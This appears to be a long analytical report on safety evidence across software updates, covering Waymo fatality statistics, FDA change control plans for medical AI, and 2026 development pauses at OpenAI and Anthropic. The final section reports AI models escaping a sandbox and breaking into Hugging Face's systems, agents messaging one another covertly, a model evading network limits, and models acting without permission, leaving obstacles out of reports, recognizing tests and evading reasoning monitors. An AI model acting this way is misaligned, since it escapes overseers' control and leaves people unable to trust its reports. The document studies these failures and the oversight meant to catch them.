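Deaths are so rare that even 270 million miles don't settle much. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a system causes deaths at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than the average, a tester needs enough miles that a system at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

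e^(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *m* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3.0/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

The requirement of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The American average includes deaths that somebody else caused, so a fair test has to count them for Waymo too. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's 270 million miles are therefore well short of the requirement.

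A good system could also fail this test. One that was five times safer than human drivers would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below average, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Tesla's driverless service must drive many more miles before its death rate can be meaningfully compared with that of human drivers. Human drivers would average about 0.02 deaths over two million miles, so driving that far without a death is almost no evidence of greater safety.

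Injury crashes are several hundred times more common than fatal ones, so they provide evidence sooner. A company can reasonably take a large fall in injury crashes as a sign that deaths will fall too, but the two may not fall equally. A new kind of failure, such as driving at speed into a road crew, could cause many deaths in a few crashes.

### Whether the evidence survives an update

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout, but Waymo's changes. The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and 270 million within about a year, which is roughly 3.4 million miles a week. At that rate, a single version would need more than a year and a half to drive 275 million miles, and Waymo releases new software much more often than that.

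On a strict view, each update therefore sets the count back to zero. An update's effects are hardest to predict in behaviour that engineers did not expect it to change. Pan, Hong and Xie's principle that evidence holds only for the exact configuration tested supports the strict view. The school-bus fault supports it too, because if Waymo was right that the fault arrived with the release of 20 August 2025, the company's first 100 million miles contained no warning of it.

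The opposite view is that Waymo's miles are evidence of how well its process for building and checking software works, and that this process changes less than the software does. Engineers can keep most of the code, replay old journeys in simulation and try each release on a few cars first. The company's record has held up through many releases. In December 2025 NPR reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and a year later the figure for serious crashes was 95%. If dozens of past updates have left the cars much safer than human drivers, the next one probably will too.

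Suppose, as a rough approximation, that Waymo makes one important change every 13 weeks, that its cars drive 44 million miles in that time, and that each change preserves a share *f* of the earlier evidence. In the long run, the evidence available just before each change is then worth 44/(1 − *f*) million miles.

| Share of evidence that survives each change | Value of the evidence by the next change |
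|---|---|
| None | 44 million miles |
| 50% | 88 million miles |
| 80% | 220 million miles |
| 90% | 440 million miles |

To keep the equivalent of 275 million miles of evidence, Waymo would need about 84% of its past miles to still count after each update. Nobody can measure that share directly, but it should be high for a corrected map, low for a retrained driving model, and lower still when the cars start using a new kind of road. The second view seems right for ordinary updates and common kinds of crash. The strict view is safer for rare disasters, because a release process can have a good record for years before it lets through an update that causes one.

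Waymo could make the question easier to answer by publishing its crash rate for each major release, because a running total hides recent changes. If the crash rate doubled over the latest 20 million miles, the reduction across all 270 million would fall only from 82% to about 81%.

Tesla has to show that its evidence still applies after a bigger change, the move from supervised to unsupervised driving. Data from its customers' driving show how often people take over, but not how many of those moments would have ended in a crash. People will also miss some of the mistakes they are meant to catch, and NHTSA's findings on Autopilot suggest that they miss many. A regulator could reduce disputes after each update by agreeing with either company beforehand which changes need new evidence, as the US does for some medical AI.

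## The US rule for updating medical AI: approving changes in advance

US law lets a medical AI company agree in advance with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on which updates need a new review. The company writes a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), which lists the changes it intends to make to a device and the tests each one must pass. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can release those changes without applying again.

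### The trouble with approving a fixed version

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This approach suits a scalpel better than software that a company could retrain every month. Manufacturers need only document minor changes, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission, whether it is a repair or a new feature.

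Suppose a company finds that its scan-reading software misses more tumours on a new type of scanner. It might retrain the model in a month and then wait several more for FDA's decision, while hospitals keep using the worse version. According to FDA's database, a 2025 submission for Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose lung disease, took 130 days from receipt to decision. Four changes reviewed one after another at that pace would take about 17 months. The company could combine them in one submission, but then finished repairs would have to wait for unfinished ones. It could also decide that a small improvement isn't worth a submission.

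By June 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers generally lock them after authorization, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring such devices.

### What goes into a plan

FDA proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a firm legal basis in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't rely on a later update to meet that standard.

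FDA set out the details in its final guidance of December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, and reissued it in August 2025 with the same three parts. The guidance is only a recommendation, but a company that departs from an authorized plan can break the law, and FDA can then seize the device.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance expected from it. It also covers how often updates will be released, whether people or software will apply them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

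The *modification protocol* explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it, release it and tell users. The company sets the pass marks in advance and keeps its test data separate from its training data. It compares each new version with the original as well as with the previous one. Otherwise, five updates that each lose two points of accuracy could all pass a test that allows a loss of three, and leave the device ten points worse.

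If a version misses its pass mark, the company must record the failure and not release the change. The company may repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible if, say, a data file was corrupted, but it could also let a borderline version pass by luck.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, including how they affect one another. Developers of AI assistants could benefit from copying this part, since OpenAI tested the components of its GPT-4o update separately and missed their combined effects.

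FDA thus reviews the release gate once, and the company then applies it to every update.

### Improving a device or giving it a new job

A plan can't change a device's intended use. FDA also generally expects the *indications for use*, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, to stay the same, because it finds most changes to them hard to judge in advance. The guidance illustrates the line with invented devices:

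| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies | Predicting an emergency before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more phones with good enough cameras | Using heat-sensing cameras, or giving results directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, judged against a different standard of correctness from the one in the plan |

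In the first example, the company retrained the model to make it more sensitive and noticed that the new version could also predict emergencies. The company still needs a new submission before it can claim this unintended ability, because its plan contained no way to test predictions.

Whether a change can be approved in advance therefore depends more on the device's purpose and the tests the company has agreed to run than on how much of the software changes. A plan can allow an entirely new model architecture, but not a version that gives much the same analysis to patients instead of doctors.

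This only roughly matches the difference between reliability work and capability upgrades. A plan can cover running on more phones, which is a modest new capability, while a hardening measure that nobody foresaw may need a new submission. For the refund shop, an equivalent plan might cover retraining the agent to make fewer mistakes, but letting it handle exchanges would need new approval. A general-purpose assistant would be much harder to fit into such a scheme because people use it for almost anything, which also makes it hard to give one a readiness level.

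### One device and its first update

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, checks chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It reports either that a scan suggests the disease or that the result is inconclusive.

FDA authorized the original version in 2024 despite strong reservations, according to its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*. The agency disagreed with the study's performance targets and worried that the test scans, which dated from 2005 to 2018, might not represent modern equipment. It concluded that the software offered a "small probable benefit" and required a further study with modern scans after release.

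In November 2025 the FDA cleared a plan that allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, add training data and add inputs other than the scan. The plan requires each new version to perform at least about as well as the previous one, according to the summary published with the clearance (FDA, 2025).

Imvaria's version 2 adds a second model, which also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) report how version 2 performed against the plan's limits. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease that the software flags, and *specificity* is the share of other patients that it doesn't flag. Version 2 had to exceed a minimum for each and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either. The paper dates the plan to the original authorization,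 but FDA's summary presents it as an addition to the original device.

| | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30% | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity | 80% | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |

Version 2 passed. The two versions disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. The update therefore lost two of version 1's 222 correct answers. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the result is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse but weak evidence that it is better.

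The limits are loose. A version that truly found only 35% of cases would satisfy both limits on sensitivity. With so few patients, though, this would have been hard to prove, because the version would need to flag about 33 of the 83 to show convincingly that its true rate was above 30%. Version 1 flagged only one more than that. A worse version could pass more easily in a larger test, so FDA should not rely on small samples to make up for generous limits.

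If version 2 had missed its limits, Imvaria would have had to keep version 1 in use. The company still keeps version 1 for patients with no lung capacity measurement, who made up 29 of the 300.

A weakness of the study is that Imvaria tested version 2 on the same 300 patients as version 1. This makes the comparison fair and cheap, but it relies on the old scans that FDA had doubts about. If Imvaria tests many more versions on them, some will pass partly by luck. The evidence is also weaker for the 137 patients with the more detailed scans that the software is meant for. Version 2's specificity in that group was 84.5%, but the confidence interval extends down to 76%, below the 80% minimum. Reusing known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue, but a company could still add recent cases each year, and FDA asks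 in its guidance how newer data will supplement or replace the old.

### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have used the scheme. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of them, or 5.4%, had such a plan.

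Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorized in 2024. This is the highest rate, at 16.7%, and it still means that five in six devices had no plan. The consultancy Innolitics found plans for 30 of 295 devices cleared in 2025, or 10%. Together, these counts give 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the counts must use different methods or at least one must be wrong.

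Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity. They found that companies with different levels of experience could get plans authorized, and concluded that other barriers remain unidentified. Timing may be part of the explanation, since the FDA did not finish its guidance until December 2024. Companies also have to put work into a plan before they know whether they will want the changes, and some may not intend to change their devices much.

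### Objections to the plans

One objection is that the plans are too narrow. A manufacturer has to list its changes before it learns what goes wrong in hospitals, so the plan is least useful for unexpected faults, which may be the ones most in need of a quick repair. Manufacturers can ask FDA to amend a plan, but this usually requires another submission.

The reply is that FDA can't judge a change that nobody has described. Under the guidance, more comprehensive testing can also support a plan that covers a broader set of changes. Fibresolve's plan is already fairly broad in method, since it lets Imvaria replace the model's architecture. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a surgeons' society white paper, adds that without good plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that help patients. The plans seem worth having for routine improvements, but they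 don't remove the delay for changes nobody anticipated.

A more serious criticism is that regulators learn too little after release. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual degradation, because a slow decline isn't a reportable event. If a program's sensitivity falls from 55% to 45%, each extra missed patient looks much like the ones it missed before. Doctors may also take months to learn the right diagnosis, so complaints reveal problems even more slowly here than they did with Claude Code.

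Recalls show that problems appear after authorization. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices, 60 of which had a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorization. In a study of 903 devices, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found more recalls among devices that lacked information on supporting clinical studies. Neither finding shows whether plans make devices safer or riskier. That would require comparing similar devices with and without plans.

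FDA's defence is that a plan can require more monitoring than a device would otherwise get. The law lets the agency demand notification when a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. In its guidance, FDA tells manufacturers to describe how they will monitor safety and performance, and asks whether they have criteria for a rollback. But much of this is only recommended. FDA could reasonably make regular checks on recent cases a condition of every plan, as it required one new study for Fibresolve.

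The public also learns little about some plans. Dabek and colleagues checked the public documents for four elements: the list of changes, the protocol, the way users would hear about updates, and the impact assessment. They found all four for 72% of the plans. FDA's guidance recommends publishing summaries of planned changes, tests and performance requirements, but lets companies withhold trade secrets. That exception is reasonable for training methods but hard to justify for pass marks. For example, FDA's summary of the Fibresolve plan omits the 10-point margin. A hospital needs that figure to know how much worse an update could be, and publishing it would reveal almost nothing about how the model works.

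### Planned changes under European law

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. A high-risk system must undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law, after any substantial modification. Changes that the provider defined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are exempt.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) identifies two gaps. The Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the changes, and the EU's law on medical devices has no direct equivalent of the Act's "substantial modification". The device law leaves changes mainly to the manufacturer's quality system and to notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices. A planned update might therefore be exempt from reassessment under one law but still need review under the other. A manufacturer that sells in both the US and the EU could base its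 European documents on its FDA plan, but can't yet be sure the same level of detail will be enough.

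## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

AI agents can do harm even while their developer is testing them, whereas a scan-reading program harms nobody while it stays on the company's own computers, so the FDA can wait until the company applies to sell it. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that more than 1,000 agents took part.

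By the end of November, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had both postponed work on more capable models and moved effort into hardening.

### What OpenAI stopped

Many tasks in *reinforcement learning*, the score-based training that went wrong with GPT-4o, involve running code or using tools, so a model can affect real computers long before its release.

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It allowed code to run again fairly quickly under tighter restrictions, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

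In early August OpenAI found a second reason to slow down while testing Astra, a model in development that had played no part in the break-in. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that defines the level, requires safeguards during the development of such a model even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

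On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety, and that other research and product work continued. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and launched GPT-6 Astra a few days later.

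Then, on 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If that procedure covered this run, staff were about two hours late. The delay came after the alert, whereas with GPT-4o and Claude Code the slowest step had been noticing the fault.

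OpenAI responded by halting training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had added further safeguards.

### What the hardening cost

OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a total. Forlini reported that experts told Fortune the computing power for investigating the break-in alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

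At OpenAI, automated detectors check a model's activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output, though the share varies a lot between kinds of work.

If OpenAI had a fixed amount of computing power for this work, monitoring would reduce the amount it could do by about 17%, since 100/120 is about 83%. Over a year, that is equivalent to stopping the monitored work for almost nine weeks. The permanent monitoring may therefore reduce OpenAI's capability work more than the two-week pause did, although the company can make up some of the loss by buying more chips.

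Safeguards also inconvenience customers. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass monitoring costs directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent had been running for a long time. A cap on refunds can similarly block legitimate refunds.

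### Why a later patch would have been too late

After the break-in, OpenAI tested the protections its released products had at the time and concluded that they would have stopped it. OpenAI had not applied the same protections throughout its research. It had monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which models used tools.

That would be a sensible order of work if the danger began at release. Okumoto and Goel's rule for when to stop testing rests on the same assumption, because it counts only the time and money spent on testing. Suppose instead that each day of testing the refund agent carries a one-in-1,000 chance of harm costing 10,000. This adds 10, on average, to the daily cost of 4. Under the rule, the shop would then stop testing after about 7 days instead of 32, and release the software with 70 faults instead of 20.

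This is clearly bad advice, because those faults would reach customers. The shop should make the tests safer before it runs many of them. If better isolation cut the daily chance of harm to one in 100,000, the extra cost would fall to 0.1 and the best testing time would return to about 32 days. So some hardening has to come before testing and training, even when the product is immature and nobody outside the company uses it.

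By November, OpenAI had built this into its stages of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research in isolated environments, use by the company's own staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. As a model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software.

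NASA's scale and the machine learning version by Lavin and colleagues both put most software hardening near the end. OpenAI's stages still leave product hardening until later, but move the hardening of the development environment earlier.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it said it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

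According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at completing complex tasks and less "lazy", which is developers' term for stopping before a task is finished, often because of an obstacle. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*.

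Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and getting it to persist through difficulties. The refund agent shows how one change can affect both. If the payment system rejects a valid refund, an agent that gives up easily leaves the customer waiting, but a more persistent one might find a staff account it was never meant to use and pay the refund from there.

Suppose that, out of 100 difficult requests, the old agent completes 80 properly, passes 19 to staff and takes an unauthorized action on one. The new agent completes 90, passes six to staff and takes an unauthorized action on four. If a completed request is worth 1, a request passed to staff is worth nothing, and an unauthorized action does *L* of harm, the old agent is worth 80 − *L* and the new one 90 − 4*L*. The new agent is better only if an unauthorized action does less than about 3.3 times as much harm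 as a completed request does good. That might be true of an agent that searches a product catalogue, but is unlikely for one that handles money.

Poor reporting increases *L*. If the agent reports that it used the staff account, the shop can reverse the payment and close the gap that afternoon. Otherwise, the agent may keep using the account for weeks.

OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, rather than release the model and try to fix these faults afterwards. That plan seems the better choice for a fault that can hide its own effects. The episode fits the finding by Rabanser and colleagues that agents' reliability has improved less than their accuracy.

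### What improved in GPT-6.2 Astra, and what got worse

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last version OpenAI had released. The capability results come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes most of the safety results from the system card.

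| Test or behaviour | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Professional work in many steps | 5.2 points higher, at under a third of the cost |
| Scientific work on a computer | 9 points higher, at under a third of the cost |
| Long projects in fields such as finance | 6.2 points higher, with 22% fewer output tokens |
| Most alignment tests | About the same |
| Improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Fewer |
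| Leaving known obstacles out of its reports | More often |
| Resisting attempts to talk it out of its rules | Worse at first, so OpenAI changed which requests it refuses |
| Signs that it recognizes a test | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better at it in some tests |

Capability improved a great deal. On reliability, GPT-6.2 Astra seems to stay within its limits somewhat better than GPT-6 Astra, but it is worse at one part of reporting, and problems with reporting were among the reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may not mention, for example, that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. That is a reasonable patch, but a shop that builds a refund agent directly on the model would have to write and test its own similar instructions.

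Outsiders cannot easily judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Free Press Journal reports that The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not say which two evaluations had gone badly.

The results on test recognition make the unchanged alignment scores less reassuring. Suppose a model oversteps its authority only when it doesn't realize it is being tested. If it recognizes half of its tests and oversteps in 2% of them overall, its true rate is 4%. If a later version recognizes three quarters of its tests and still scores 2%, its true rate has doubled to 8%. Mowshowitz similarly argues that equal scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because its evaluations are becoming more misleading. This is plausible, but nobody knows how often the models recognize tests without showing it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

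### Anthropic's delayed training run

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried by the Hugging Face incident and by the growing use of AI to build its own successors. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

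On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of *pretraining* for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

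The risk of theft is a good reason to wait before training a model rather than before releasing it. Once the weights exist, somebody can steal them, and Anthropic can't patch or withdraw a stolen copy.

In recent months Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no date for their return. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers may matter more than the six-week pause, because they change how the company divides its effort after training resumes.

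Anthropic will start pretraining in January only if it is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment; otherwise it will extend the delay. Much of its other work has continued. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But it has put the general release of some newer models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

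Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The pauses are meant to let people study a model before it helps build the next one. According to OpenAI's system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a model could otherwise change test results or introduce weaknesses into research software, and the damage might look like ordinary work. Replacing the faulty model would then not be enough, because its successor could already have inherited the problem.

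### Were the pauses long enough?

The six-week pause was short compared with the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. OpenAI's pause lasted only two weeks, which seems especially short given that another model got past its network restrictions 23 days after the large run restarted.

The second incident appears much less serious than the first. The model reached a public chatbot, not another company's internal systems, and the alert came within minutes. According to Forlini, OpenAI seems not to have known in the earlier case that its agents had been leaving one another messages for months. The August hardening probably helped, but it did not prevent the second incident.

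A short pause can give a company enough time to build a safeguard, but rarely enough to show that the safeguard works. If serious incidents occurred about once every 60 days, a company would have a 79% chance of getting through two weeks without one even if it had changed nothing. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen, it would need about 180 days of normal work without an incident.

Deliberate attacks can provide evidence sooner, just as Waymo can look for lane closures instead of waiting for its cars to encounter them. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to get out of its research systems. These trials cover only the methods the models generate, but the models can make thousands of attempts before a training run begins.

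Ending a pause when the evidence is good enough therefore makes more sense than ending it on a set date. Both companies say they do this. OpenAI held its largest run until it had met new requirements, and Anthropic says it will extend its delay if necessary. But neither has said publicly how much evidence would be enough, so a critic can't tell whether a six-week delay is too short or too long.

### What rivals gain from a pause

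Amodei called Anthropic's delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of the US lead over Chinese companies, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months at most. Google has not slowed in the same way and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

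So far, the commercial cost looks modest. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with a cheaper and more capable product within weeks of the planned release date. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% the morning of its announcement, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The delay could still be expensive when rivals release models that Anthropic would otherwise have matched.

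Competition can also offset some or all of the benefit of better safeguards. *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models developers who each divide their investment between safety and performance. Higher performance improves a developer's chance of winning the competition but makes its system harder to keep safe. When researchers find a cheaper way to make systems safe, developers can accept the lower risk or pursue more performance until some or all of the added safety is gone. Competition encourages them to pursue performance.

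A much simpler version of the model shows how this can happen. Two labs choose performance levels *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each wins a share of a market worth 1 in proportion to its performance. The chance of a disaster is *k*(*p*₁ + *p*₂), where better safety methods reduce *k*. A disaster destroys the market and costs each lab a further *D*. The first lab's expected gain is

*p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) × (1 − *k*(*p*₁ + *p*₂)) − *Dk*(*p*₁ + *p*₂).

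If each lab makes the best choice it can given what the other does, they choose equal performance, and the chance of a disaster is

1/(2(1 + *D*)).

This result doesn't depend on *k*. If *D* is 4, the chance of a disaster is 10% however good the safety methods are. When a discovery halves *k*, both labs double their performance, and the risk returns to 10%. If a rule held both labs to their old performance, the same discovery would cut the risk to 5%.

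The result is extreme because the assumptions are simple, and in practice some of the benefit would probably remain. But the result still supports the kind of legal limit on speed that Amodei wants, because safety research may achieve much less if every developer uses it to go faster. It also suggests that a company's spending on safeguards is a poor measure of how safe its models are.

In the same calculation, a company that slows down alone loses market share but still reduces the risk of a disaster. If one lab halves its performance, its market share falls from 50% to 35%. Its rival's best choice is to slow down too, by about 9%, because it now has most of the market and less to gain from going faster. The chance of a disaster falls from 10% to about 7%.

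That would change if the rival cared much less about a disaster, or if it used the pause to overtake and then set the pace itself. Opponents of a slowdown have this in mind when they argue that restrictions could let China outpace the United States. Amodei accepts part of the argument, and combines his proposals with tighter limits on advanced chip sales to China and better protection against model theft. The lead is so small that these measures seem necessary for a long slowdown, but that is not a good reason to reject a delay of a few weeks.

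### Who decides when a model is safe enough

Both companies set their own standards and judge whether they have met them. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product, even when it decides well.

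Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check when the work is finished. It accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors therefore knew about the delay a month before Amodei presented it as an example to others.

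Unlike the Pentagon's gate for weapons, OpenAI's has at least some force, since it stopped a model weeks before its planned launch. But a company may approve a model that an outsider would question.

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra, for example, its most aligned model to date, partly because of a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never tried.

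The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the same two models in different simulations and got nearly the opposite result. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized simulated attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye. In some runs, Astra continued after the testers had explicitly told it that the targets were out of scope. The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

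Both results can be correct. OpenAI tested for something close to a failure it already knew about, and a model can improve on that kind of case while getting worse on others. A few days after the launch, the company added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A developer that both designs the tests and sets the pass mark can easily miss this kind of regression, even if it tries hard to find one.

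Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each leading company so that they can check training as well as finished models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators with limited access could still run their own tests on each model before its release, as the UK institute did.

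The companies could also publish their pass marks before they test a model. They could still set the marks too low, but they could not lower them unnoticed after seeing the results. If OpenAI had published its limits on unauthorized actions and misleading reports before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could now check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met them.
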